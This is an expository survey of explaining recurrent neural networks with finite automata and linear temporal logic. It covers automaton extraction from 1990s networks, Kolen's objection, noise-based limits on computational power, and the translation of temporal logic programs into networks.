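# Explaining the temporal behaviour of recurrent networks with automata and temporal logic

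## Recurrent networks, finite automata and temporal logic

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores relevant information from earlier items in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Engineers use these networks for tasks such as speech recognition, time series prediction and robot control. The networks need the hidden state to work, but it also makes them hard to check. A network may well track whether an alarm has sounded since the last reset, yet no label shows which of its several hundred numbers record this.

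Since about 1990, researchers have tried to describe what a recurrent network does over time in a symbolic notation that people can read and a computer can check. The usual notations are finite automata, temporal logic programs (sets of if-then rules with temporal operators) and formulas of linear temporal logic. Researchers can also put rules written by an expert into a network before training. The wider field is called neural-symbolic computing, and *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) lists representation, extraction, reasoning and learning as the main characteristics of the field's systems. Researchers who study behaviour over time mainly ask how a network can represent temporal knowledge, how it can learn that knowledge from examples, and whether a description extracted from a network is true of that network.

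### The recurrent acceptor

At each step t the network applies one function to its previous hidden state and the current input:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Training sets the weights inside f, and the network applies the same f at every step. An output map g turns the hidden state into the network's output, yₜ = g(hₜ), which might be a forecast, a label or a probability for each possible next word.

Much of the theory concerns networks that output only yes or no. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) start from a finite alphabet of symbols, each encoded as a vector, typically with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A word is any finite sequence of symbols. The network starts in a fixed hidden state (typically all zeros) and processes the word, after which a binary classifier maps the final hidden state to "accept" or "reject". Such a network is an acceptor, and the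 set of words it accepts is its language. On this view, explaining an acceptor means finding a readable description of its language.

Take the language "some a is immediately followed by b" over the alphabet a, b, c. It contains ab, cab and abca, but not ba or acb. Two hidden units are enough to recognise it. Call them p and d, start both at 0, and update them on each symbol as follows:

- p becomes 1 if the current symbol is a, and 0 otherwise.
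- d becomes 1 if 2·(old d) + (old p) + (1 if the current symbol is b, else 0) exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

The unit p records whether the latest symbol was an a. The unit d switches on when a b arrives immediately after an a, and stays on because its previous value alone contributes 2. The classifier accepts when d = 1. Trained networks are rarely this neat. They tend to spread the same two facts over many units, as real numbers that never quite reach 0 or 1, which makes the networks hard to interpret.

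### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, also reads a word symbol by symbol, but it has only finitely many states. It consists of these states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a word if the word leads from the start state to an accepting state.

Whatever the machine can use about the past has to be in its current state. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic*, illustrate this with a coffee machine that charges 25 cents and takes coins of 5, 10 and 20. It has six states, one for each running total up to the price, and which coins made up the total makes no difference. For "some a is immediately followed by b", three states suffice:

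| State | What the word so far looks like | on a | on b | on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | no ab yet, and it does not end in a | q1 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | no ab yet, and it ends in a | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 (accepting) | ab has occurred | q2 | q2 | q2 |

Two words u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every word w, uw belongs to L exactly when vw does. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that L is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts it, if and only if this relation divides all words into finitely many classes. Different automata can accept the same language, but equivalent words can share a state, so the minimal DFA has one state per class. In the example, c and ca are in different classes because adding b gives cb, which is outside the language, and cab, which is inside it. The words ab and aba are in the same class because both already contain ab, so every continuation of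 either is in the language.

The two-unit network distinguishes that last pair, since its hidden state (p, d) is (0, 1) after ab and (1, 1) after aba. It has four reachable hidden states, one more than the minimal DFA, because it keeps recording whether the latest symbol was an a even when this no longer matters. Straubing and Weil describe a standard procedure for merging such surplus states. It first marks every pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects. It then marks any pair that some symbol leads into a marked pair, repeats this step until nothing changes, and merges the pairs that remain unmarked. In this network, the first pass separates states with d = 0 from those with d = 1, and the symbol b then separates (0, 0) from (1, 0). The pair (0, 1) and (1, 1) is never marked, so those two states merge.

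The theorem is also used beyond recurrent networks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) takes it as the conceptual basis for a test of sequence models, including models of the board game Othello. Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, and with unlimited precision an acceptor's language can have infinitely many classes. By the theorem, no DFA then matches the network on all words, so an automaton extracted from it can only be an approximation.

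### Linear temporal logic on finite words

A reader has to trace an automaton, step by step, to find out what it accepts. A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is instead a statement about the word, in ordinary propositional logic plus operators over time. Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for sequences that never end. Acceptors read finite words, so what matters here is the finite reading, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined in 2013. On a word of n symbols, every formula is true or false at each position i:

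| Formula | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|
| a | the symbol at i is a |
| X φ ("next") | i < n and φ holds at i+1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ at every position from i to j−1 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some j ≥ i |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at every j ≥ i |
| Y φ ("yesterday") | i > 1 and φ holds at i−1 |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ holds at some j ≤ i, and φ at every position from j+1 to i |
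| O φ ("once") | φ holds at some j ≤ i |
| H φ ("historically") | φ holds at every j ≤ i |

A word satisfies a future formula if the formula holds at the first position. A formula built only from past operators must hold at the last position instead, as in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026). Conventions differ between papers. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) mixes both families of operators in one logic. The lecture text *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) uses a strict "until" that skips the current position, so it needs no separate "next" operator because X φ can be written as "false until φ".

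At the last position of a finite word, X φ is false whatever φ is, because no position follows. Many authors add a weak next, which is always true at the last position, and *LeanLTL* (2025) defines both. The running example is F(a ∧ X b), where ∧ means "and", and the word ba does not satisfy it. If the weak next replaced X, every word that ends in a, including ba, would also satisfy the formula. On infinite sequences, G F φ (φ recurs for ever) and F G φ (from some point on, φ always holds) mean different things, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on finite words both reduce to "φ holds at the last position".

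The past form of the example is O(b ∧ Y a): at some point there was a b with an a just before it. This is how the word cab fares in each form, with the deciding value of each formula in bold:

| | position 1: c | position 2: a | position 3: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X b | false | true | false |
| a ∧ X b | false | true | false |
| F(a ∧ X b) | **true** | true | false |
| Y a | false | false | true |
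| b ∧ Y a | false | false | true |
| O(b ∧ Y a) | false | false | **true** |
| DFA state after the symbol | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| network's (p, d) after the symbol | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Filling in this table by hand means working from right to left for the future formula and from left to right for the past one. A recurrent network also works from left to right. The value of a past operator depends only on what holds now and what held one step ago. For example, O φ is true if φ is true now or O φ was true one step ago. Each past operator therefore needs one bit of memory with an update rule. In the two-unit network, d is the bit for O(b ∧ Y a), and p stores whether a holds so that Y a can be evaluated one step later.

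De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note that pure-past LTL defines the same languages as the future version, although translating a past formula into a future one is computationally demanding. The advantage of the past form is that its DFA is at most singly exponential in the formula's length, whereas the DFA for a future formula can be doubly exponential.

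### Star-free languages and parity

Every LTL formula on finite words has an equivalent DFA, but some DFAs have no equivalent LTL formula. LTL can define exactly the star-free languages, which are those that can be built from single symbols and the empty set by union, concatenation and complement, without the star. In ordinary regular expressions, the star stands for any number of repetitions.

Some languages that seem to need the star can be defined without it. The set of all words is the complement of the empty set. If we call this set All, the running example becomes All·a·b·All. Even (ab)*, any number of repetitions of ab, is star-free. Over the alphabet a, b, Straubing and Weil characterise its nonempty words as those that start with a, end with b and contain neither aa nor bb. The results of Kamp (1968), Schützenberger (1965), and McNaughton and Papert (1971) combine to show that LTL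 and star-free expressions define the same languages.

LTL cannot count modulo a number. The standard example is parity, the language of words with an even number of a's. Its minimal DFA has two states, even and odd; each a switches between them, and other symbols leave the state unchanged. *Algebraic recognizability of languages* defines a DFA as counter-free if, whenever some repetition of a word u leads from a state back to itself, a single u does too. According to *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025), a language is star-free exactly when its minimal DFA is counter-free. The parity automaton is not counter-free, because aa leads from even back to even but a single a leads to odd. So parity is not star-free, and no LTL formula defines it. LTL can count up to a fixed bound; for example, F(a ∧ X F a) expresses "at least two a's".

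Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022), in *Automata Cascades*, make the same distinction in terms of components. A flip-flop is a two-state automaton that stores one bit, which each input sets, resets or leaves unchanged. Chains of flip-flops, in which every component receives the input and the outputs of the components before it, accept precisely the star-free languages. Other regular languages need further components, such as counters modulo n. The hidden units p and d form a chain of two flip-flops. Parity needs a unit that changes from h to 1−h on every a, which a recurrent network can also implement. A network that has learned parity can therefore be explained exactly by a two-state automaton but not by an LTL formula.

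De Giacomo and Vardi address this gap with linear dynamic logic, which places regular expressions inside the temporal operators and can therefore express all regular languages. Reasoning in it has the same worst-case complexity as in LTL. Even for a star-free language, a short formula may be hard to find. Straubing and Weil report that deciding whether a DFA accepts a star-free language is PSPACE-complete. One known translation from a counter-free DFA to first-order logic, which has the same expressive power as LTL, yields a formula doubly exponential in the size of the automaton.

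### Reading a description out of a network

White-box extraction uses the network's hidden states or weights. On the two-unit network, it would run some words, collect the four vectors that occur, record how each symbol moves the network between them, and merge the surplus pair. Black-box extraction uses only whether the network accepts or rejects chosen words. It would distinguish the histories c and ca because the network rejects cb and accepts cab. Black-box extraction works on any acceptor, whatever its architecture, but by itself it does not show how the hidden state is organised.

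Ghosh and Neider argue that automata describe how a language is computed but not what the language is, whereas a formula such as F(a ∧ X b) is close to an English sentence. They add that automata extracted from networks can have hundreds of states. This is a fair point, but for parity the automaton is plainly the more readable of the two. A DFA from black-box extraction also shows only one way to compute the language, which may not be how the network computes it. Only evidence about the hidden states can show whether it is.

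A description of any form can be right about the task and wrong about the network. Suppose a network trained on the running example, F(a ∧ X b), has instead learned a looser rule, F(a ∧ F b), and accepts whenever an a comes anywhere before a b. Then F(a ∧ X b) has perfect task accuracy but misdescribes the network. F(a ∧ F b) is the better explanation, even though it gets the task wrong, because it describes the network perfectly and so exposes the fault. Agreement with the network is called fidelity. Ghosh and Neider use its complement, the explanation error, which is the probability that the formula and the network disagree on a word drawn from a given distribution.

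Fidelity depends a good deal on the distribution of test words. Among the 27 words of length three, the two formulas disagree only on acb, so F(a ∧ X b) would have a fidelity of about 96% on this network. Among the 59,049 words of length ten, they disagree on 11,567, and its fidelity falls to about 80%. A PAC guarantee, which bounds the error with a chosen confidence, holds only for the distribution that supplied the test words.

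## 1989 to 1999: finite automata read out of small networks

The first recurrent networks that researchers explained with automata had roughly four to ten hidden units. They learned artificial languages over the symbols 0 and 1, so researchers could compare the extracted automata with the correct DFA. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland worked on small networks of this kind in 1989, and Omlin and Giles (1996) credit them as forerunners. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) and Watrous and Kuhn soon trained networks on families of languages and extracted an automaton from each. They described this work in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* and *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, respectively.

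### Second-order networks and the Tomita grammars

In an ordinary (first-order) recurrent network, each unit adds a contribution from the previous hidden state to a contribution from the current symbol. Both groups used second-order networks, which multiply the two:

Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ · Sⱼ(t) · Iₖ(t) )

Sⱼ(t) is the value of hidden unit j, Iₖ(t) is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for all others, and g is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only one Iₖ is non-zero at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix, much as each symbol has its own column in a DFA's transition table. Giles, Miller and colleagues argue in a companion conference paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, that this makes state transitions very easy to learn.

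A single unit can compute parity if its recurrent weight depends on the input symbol. Suppose the unit starts near 0.995 and follows hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁) on a 0 and hₜ = tanh(−3hₜ₋₁) on a 1. Its sign stays the same on every 0 and flips on every 1, so a positive value means it has read an even number of 1s. A single first-order unit with a threshold classifier cannot do this. As its old value rises, its new value either rises for both symbols or falls for both, and parity needs one behaviour for 0 and the other for 1.

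Larger first-order networks do not have this limit. In preliminary tests, Giles and colleagues obtained the same automata from first-order networks, though they converged less often and more slowly. The networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* were trained only on short words and often classified every test word correctly, including words of length up to 1,000.

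The usual test languages were the seven Tomita grammars, which Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The descriptions below follow *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). If a language needs a trap state, which is a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of, the state count includes it.

| Grammar | Words in the language | States of the minimal DFA | Definable in LTL? |
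|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* (nothing but 1s) | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 | yes |
| 3 | an even run of 0s, possibly empty, follows every odd run of 1s | 5 | no |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | yes |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | no |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | yes |

Wang and colleagues report that the automata have three to six states, but 1* needs only two. Grammars 3, 5 and 6 cannot be expressed in LTL because they require counting modulo 2 or 3.

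The grammars also differ in the share of words they accept. Grammar 1 accepts 16 of the 65,535 binary words of up to 15 symbols (counting the empty word), so a network that rejected every word would be more than 99.9% accurate on that set. Grammar 5 accepts 10,923 of them, about a sixth, and changing any one symbol of an accepted word produces a rejected one.

One hidden unit also serves as the output for training. Its target value after the last symbol is 1 for a word in the language and 0 for any other word, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Both groups computed the complete gradient of that error over the whole word. According to Watrous and Kuhn, Pollack had earlier used a truncated gradient, and his networks induced none of the ideal Tomita languages.

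### Extraction by quantisation

A trained network of this kind has a continuous state space, and the extraction method divides it into boxes. With N hidden units, it goes as follows:

1. Cut the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals. This gives q^N cells, each of which is a candidate state.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's start vector. Feed the network each symbol in turn from that vector, and record which cell the new vector falls into. Do the same from each newly found cell, using the vector that first reached it, and go breadth-first: finish all cells one symbol away from the start before going on to those two symbols away. Stop when no new cells turn up.
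3. Mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts at the vector that represents it.
4. Minimise the automaton by merging equivalent states.
5. Repeat for other values of q, beginning with 2, and choose the coarsest partition whose automaton classifies the training words correctly.

With ten hidden units, q = 2 gives 1,024 cells and q = 3 gives 59,049. The search usually reaches only a small part of them, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Later researchers often replaced the grid with clustering methods such as k-means, which group the hidden vectors the network produces.

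The method's result also depends on details unrelated to the network. Giles and colleagues note that following the branches in a different order can produce a different automaton, because a different vector may reach a cell first.

### A network with one hidden unit

A very small example shows what the cuts do. The single unit is first-order and has a range from −1 to 1:

hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + 6xₜ), with h₀ = −0.995

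Here xₜ is the current symbol, 0 or 1, and the network accepts when h is positive. While the input contains only 0s, h stays at about −0.995, because tanh(3 × −0.995) is about −0.995. The first 1 changes h to tanh(−2.985 + 6), or about 0.995, and after that neither symbol can make it negative again. The sign of h therefore records whether a 1 has occurred, which is written "once 1" in past LTL.

With q = 2, there is one cut, at 0. The search begins in the negative cell, where a 0 leads back to the same cell and a 1 leads to the positive cell. In the positive cell, both symbols lead back to the same cell. The resulting DFA is already minimal.

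Now add a cut at 0.999. If h is at 0.995 and another 1 arrives, h jumps above 0.9999. The next 0 brings it back to about 0.995. The search now finds three cells:

| Cell | Range of h | on 0 | on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | below 0 | A | B | no |
| B | 0 to 0.999 | B | C | yes |
| C | above 0.999 | B | C | yes |

The unit is in cell C when the latest symbol is a 1 and an earlier symbol was also a 1. This describes the hidden state correctly but doesn't affect which strings the network accepts. B and C both accept, and every symbol leads from either of them to B or C, so minimisation merges them and restores the two-state DFA.

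Suppose instead that the only cut is at 0.999. The start vector, −0.995, and the vector after the first 1, 0.995, now share a cell. From −0.995 both symbols lead back to that cell, so the search stops with a single state that rejects every word. The method needs its last step because checking against the training data reveals this mistake: the word 1 belongs to the language, but the automaton rejects it. Cutting too finely does no harm here, but a cut in the wrong place gives an automaton that bears little resemblance to the network.

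### The original experiments

Giles and colleagues tested the method on a grammar that they had not seen. A program generated a random automaton, which had ten states when minimised, and gave the researchers only labelled words. They trained four second-order networks, two with 6 hidden units and two with 10, on the first 1,000 words in alphabetical order. If shorter words come first, as they must for the list to contain more than repetitions of one symbol, none of these words has more than nine symbols.

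Training began with a small selection of the words. When the network had learned them, or had gone through them 1,000 times, the researchers added ten words that it still misclassified and started another cycle. Both 10-unit networks and one of the 6-unit networks converged.

Extraction then produced the same ten-state DFA from one 10-unit network at q = 2 and from the 6-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. The automata extracted at other values of q all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues guessed that the recurring ten-state automaton was correct, then checked the program's answer and found that they were right.

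The researchers also ran the trained networks on all 65,535 words of up to 15 symbols. Every network made some errors, usually on fewer than 1% of the words, while the extracted DFA makes none on words of any length. The researchers counted this in the method's favour, and it is an advantage for anyone who wants the grammar. But each of the network's errors lowers the DFA's fidelity to the network, and an engineer who planned to deploy the network would learn nothing about those errors from the DFA.

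Another experiment followed extraction through the course of training, using a 4-unit network and Tomita grammar 4. At first the extracted automaton had only a few states. The number then rose, fell again, and settled at four once the network had learned the language, whatever the value of q. (The researchers describe this grammar as rejecting more than three 0s in a row, but that would take five states. Their four-state automaton fits the usual version, which rejects 000.)

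An automaton size that stops depending on q is better evidence than a good score on test words. It suggests that the vectors in the trained network form separate groups, so finer cuts only split a group into pieces that minimisation merges again. Giles, Chen and colleagues had likewise reported in *Second-order recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference* that the automata from a well-trained network form an equivalence class.

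Omlin and Giles looked more closely at how to choose among the candidates, since a single network can yield several automata that fit the training set. They applied Occam's razor and chose the smallest consistent one. This makes sense for recovering a simple grammar, but it is more doubtful for explaining a network, because a larger automaton may capture an irregularity in the network's behaviour.

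### Kolen's objection

These extraction methods assume that the network contains a finite automaton. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this assumption is dangerous and that the methods can return illusory finite-state descriptions. He applied the criterion behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem, that two states are the same only if no future input can distinguish them. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors because they are close, even though close vectors may lead to quite different behaviour later.

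One of his examples starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step and drops the whole-number part. It labels the lowest third of the range A, the middle third B and the highest third C. The numbers 0.1 and 0.2 are both in A, but one step later the first becomes 0.2, which is still in A, and the second becomes 0.4, which is in B. An observer who sees only the letters will conclude that A is followed by A or B at random, although the rule is deterministic.

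Smaller cells do not help, because if the range is divided into n equal cells, doubling stretches each of them over exactly two cells, however large n is.

Kolen showed the same effect, called sensitivity to initial conditions, in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started 1,000 copies of the network from states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball was elongated. At the seventh step the copies first fell on both sides of the boundary that determines the output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region of the state space that the network visits. No automaton whose states are small regions of the state space can predict the network's output for long.

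In the one-unit network, by contrast, the update on a 0 shrinks any small difference between two values near 0.995 to about a thirtieth of its size. Two copies of the network that start with similar values soon become almost identical, so the exact position of the cuts mattered little as long as one separated negative from positive values. Whether extraction makes sense therefore depends on which kind of dynamics training has produced.

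Kolen's other argument, which he developed with Jordan Pollack and called "the observers' paradox", concerns the complexity of the description. An example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals an observer writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. If the wheel makes 0.15 of a turn between observations, the dot stays in each half for three or four observations at a time, and the record consists of the "sentences" rrrlll, rrrllll and rrrrlll in some order.

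The sentences from many wheels that turn at different speeds consist of n r's followed by n l's, give or take one, for every n. No finite automaton accepts exactly this language, because it would have to count an unlimited number of r's. The language is context-free, so a machine with a single stack can accept it. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length. That language is context-sensitive, and no single-stack machine can accept it. The type of language therefore depends on how the observer divides the wheel. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

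Kolen's objection has less force against acceptors. In the two-region version, any single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, so the difficult language comes from pooling many wheels. The observer of a wheel also chooses what counts as output, whereas an acceptor's own classifier fixes the set of words it accepts before anyone partitions its hidden space. A bad partition can give a wrong automaton, as the cut at 0.999 did, but it cannot change the language the automaton is supposed to describe. The objection does hold against concluding that a network works like a neat automaton because the method returned one.

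He made an exception for engineers who want the automaton and intend to throw the network away, writing that the network's dynamics may not matter to them. He compared training to the interior methods of linear programming, which move through a continuous space toward a solution at its edge.

Other researchers tried to remove the problem by changing the network. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the continuous state with a discrete step function, but kept the continuous version for training. Das and Mozer's network, DOLCE, clusters its states while it learns. It assumes that the true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights have added noise to it. Kolen objected to the step-function approach because tractable algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, among them Dana Angluin's query method, which other researchers later applied to networks. More importantly,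 a network built to have finitely many states does not show that ordinary networks have finitely many states.

### Exact arithmetic and Turing machines

Kolen's doubts had some theoretical support. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that finite recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The simulation takes linear time, and about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal machine. The networks are first-order, with no multiplication between units.

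A network with a fixed number of units can have unlimited memory because a single number can have unlimited digits. A unit can store a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction s, with the digit 3 for a 1, the digit 1 for a 0, and the top of the stack first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Computing 4s − 2 and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 gives the top bit, which here is 1. Computing 4s − 3 removes that bit and leaves 7/16, or 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining stack 0, 1. A few simple units can carry out all of these operations.

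Each removal also multiplies any error in s by 4. After ten removals, an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, larger than the whole range of the code. The theorem holds for networks whose hidden values are exact.

### What noise does to the hidden state

Real devices are not exact, and a network that must tolerate noise can recognise only the languages a finite automaton can. An argument in the style of Myhill and Nerode shows why. Suppose that after every step noise may move the hidden state to any point within a distance η, and that the network must still always answer correctly. Take two words, u and v, that are not equivalent, and a continuation w that distinguishes them. If noise could bring the network to the same hidden state after u as after v, it could give the wrong answer for uw or vw. Words from different equivalence classes must therefore lead to separate regions, each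 containing a ball of radius η. A bounded space has room for only finitely many such balls, so the language has finitely many classes and is regular.

In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) developed a theoretical framework for understanding extraction. A network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its state space like the minimal DFA for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* restates this as a requirement that the hidden space contain disjoint closed sets with non-empty interiors. The interiors must be non-empty so that the sets can absorb noise.

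In the one-unit network these sets are easy to find. If h is at least 0.38 and a 0 arrives, the new value is at least tanh(1.14), or about 0.81, and noise of up to 0.43 can lower it only to about 0.38. If a 1 arrives instead, the new value is higher still. The same calculation with the signs reversed applies to values of −0.38 and below, as long as only 0s arrive. A 1 moves any of those values into the positive set, even with the noise. Noise of this size therefore cannot put h in the wrong region, and the two regions match the two states of the minimal DFA. The regions follow from the weights and the amount of noise, not from a grid, and any partition that keeps them apart will give the right automaton.

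Casey also claimed, as a corollary, that robust networks can recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found that his proof was wrong. It relied on the false claim that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with non-empty interiors. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, because they are disjoint and infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. The argument above avoids this error by giving every region a minimum size. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, acknowledged the error and published a new proof.

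Casey assumed that the noise has a maximum size and that the network never answers wrongly. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so with some tiny probability it can carry the network from any hidden state to practically any other, which makes perfect reliability impossible. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the network answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They tracked the probability distribution over hidden states instead of a single state, and proved that under even arbitrarily small noise, provided its density satisfies a mild continuity condition, the network can recognise only regular languages. This holds however much time the network has and however precise its weights are.

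They also proved the converse: for every regular language over two symbols, some network recognises it without error as long as the noise stays below some level greater than zero. Small bounded noise therefore reduces the power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks to exactly that of finite automata.

Unbounded noise restricts what a network can recognise far more than bounded noise does. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, considered Gaussian noise and any other noise that spreads over a large enough part of the space. They showed that a network with such noise can recognise a language only if there is a fixed r such that, for every word of at least r symbols, the last r symbols determine whether the word belongs to the language. For example, the network can recognise the words that end with 0 but not the words that begin with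 0.

The proof compares two copies of the network that have different histories and then read the same symbols. At each step, with probability at least c, noise sends both copies to a state that does not depend on their previous states. After r steps, their probabilities of accepting differ by at most (1 − c)^r. If the network must be right at least 90% of the time, its probability of accepting must be at least 0.8 higher for words it should accept than for words it should reject. Once (1 − c)^r drops below 0.8, symbols before the last r can no longer affect the answer.

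None of the seven Tomita grammars passes this test. Neither does "some a is immediately followed by b", nor even "a 1 has occurred", the language of the one-unit network. In past LTL, the test allows only a fixed number of "yesterday" operators and excludes "once" and "since".

Such networks can still have useful memory, because r can be very large. Suppose that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added inside the tanh of the one-unit network. The two extreme cases are then twelve standard deviations apart, and c is about two in a billion. The bound (1 − c)^r falls below 0.8 only after some 113 million symbols. The theorem rules out a network that is right on words of every length, but no experimenter would notice this limit on words of a thousand or even a million symbols.

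### Networks that are only nearly finite-state

These theorems answer Kolen's objection for robust networks. The automaton's states do not depend on the observer, because words that the network must treat differently have to lead to separate regions. But the theorems assume robustness, and neither they nor a successful extraction can show whether a particular trained network is robust.

Changing one weight in the one-unit network shows this. Let hₜ = tanh(0.9hₜ₋₁ + 6xₜ), with the same start value. In exact arithmetic this network accepts the same words as the original, since a 0 never changes the sign of h and a 1 always makes it positive. A cut at 0 again gives the two-state DFA, which again agrees with the network on every word. But h now shrinks towards zero with every 0. After fifty 0s it is within about 0.005 of zero, and a small disturbance is enough to flip the answer. The original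 network withstands noise of 0.43 at every step, but no noise level is safe for the new one on long words, even though both yield the same automaton.

Omlin and Giles observed this kind of drift in practice. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they report that networks trained to behave like DFAs can do worse on long words, and they attribute this to the unstable internal representation of the states. They therefore set the weights by construction instead of training, and proved that any DFA can be built into a second-order network that behaves identically to it. Stable networks thus exist for every regular language, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

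A recurrent network on digital hardware is literally a finite automaton, but it can have too many states for that to explain anything. Ten hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers have up to 2^320 joint values, or about 10^96. The useful question is therefore whether a small automaton describes the network well, and on which words.

In 2017, Wang and colleagues revisited Kolen's objection and found that the automata they extracted from networks trained on the Tomita grammars hardly depended on the initial values of the hidden layer. This suggests that training on these languages tends to produce stable dynamics. The result does not extend to networks like Kolen's three-unit example, whose sensitivity comes from the weights.

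*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages by using the transient movement of the hidden state, so a finite automaton is no longer a suitable description. For the language of k a's followed by k b's, a DFA that accepts the strings with k up to n and rejects everything else needs 2n + 2 states, which is 22 for n = 10 and 202 for n = 100. Each such automaton may match the network perfectly up to its own limit, but a reader who saw only the 22-state version could not tell that the network could count further.

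## 2003 to 2011: temporal logic programs translated into networks and back

The extraction experiments of the 1990s began with trained networks whose hidden units had no assigned meaning. Artur d'Avila Garcez at City University London, Luis Lamb at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil and their doctoral student Rafael Borges instead began by writing temporal rules. They computed weights that make a network follow the rules, trained the network on examples, and then extracted a revised set of rules. Omlin and Giles had already built automata into networks in 1996, but engineers usually find it easier to write a few rules than a complete transition table, and training can start from an incomplete set of rules.

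### Logic programs and their fixed points

A logic program is a finite set of rules of the form

A ← L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

The head A is an atom, meaning a statement that is either true or false. Each condition L is an atom or a negated atom, written ∼B. If all the conditions hold, A is true. An atom counts as false if no rule makes it true. In a temporal logic program, atoms may contain temporal operators, so Y p ("p held one step ago") can appear as a condition.

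The immediate consequence operator of a program P, written T_P, turns one assignment of truth values into another. An atom is true in the new assignment exactly when it is the head of some rule whose conditions were all true in the old one. For example, P could consist of the rules B ← A and C ← B, with A held true as an external input. Starting with only A true, one application of T_P adds B and a second adds C. A third changes nothing, so {A, B, C} is a fixed point, which gives the program's conclusions for that input.

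The input has to stay on throughout. In *A Neural-Symbolic System for Temporal Reasoning*, Borges (2012) works through the same program with A supplied only as a starting value. The true atoms are then {B} after one application, {C} after two and none after three, because no rule supports A.

Some programs never settle. Another of his examples has the rules C ← B, ∼A and A ← C, ∼A. If B is held true, the set of true atoms cycles endlessly from {B} to {B, C} to {A, B, C} and back to {B}. This cannot happen in an acyclic program. If we draw an arrow from every condition to the head of its rule, the program is acyclic when no path of arrows returns to its starting point. T_P then reaches a single fixed point in at most as many applications as there are arrows in the longest path.

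### From rules to weights

The translation into a network comes from CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), a system d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha published in 1999. The network has an input unit for every atom that appears as a condition, a hidden unit for every rule, and an output unit for every atom that appears as a head. Each hidden unit acts as an AND over the conditions of its rule, and each output unit acts as an OR over the rules that have its atom as their head. One pass through the network therefore applies T_P once. Links of weight 1 copy each output back to the input unit for the same atom, and repeated passes bring the network to the fixed point.

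Borges explains why CILP replaced two older designs. One of them, KBANN, represented "false" by values just above 0, and enough of these could add up to something that looked true. The other used hard thresholds, which backpropagation cannot train. CILP units instead have a smooth activation function that runs from −1 to 1:

φ(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βx)) − 1

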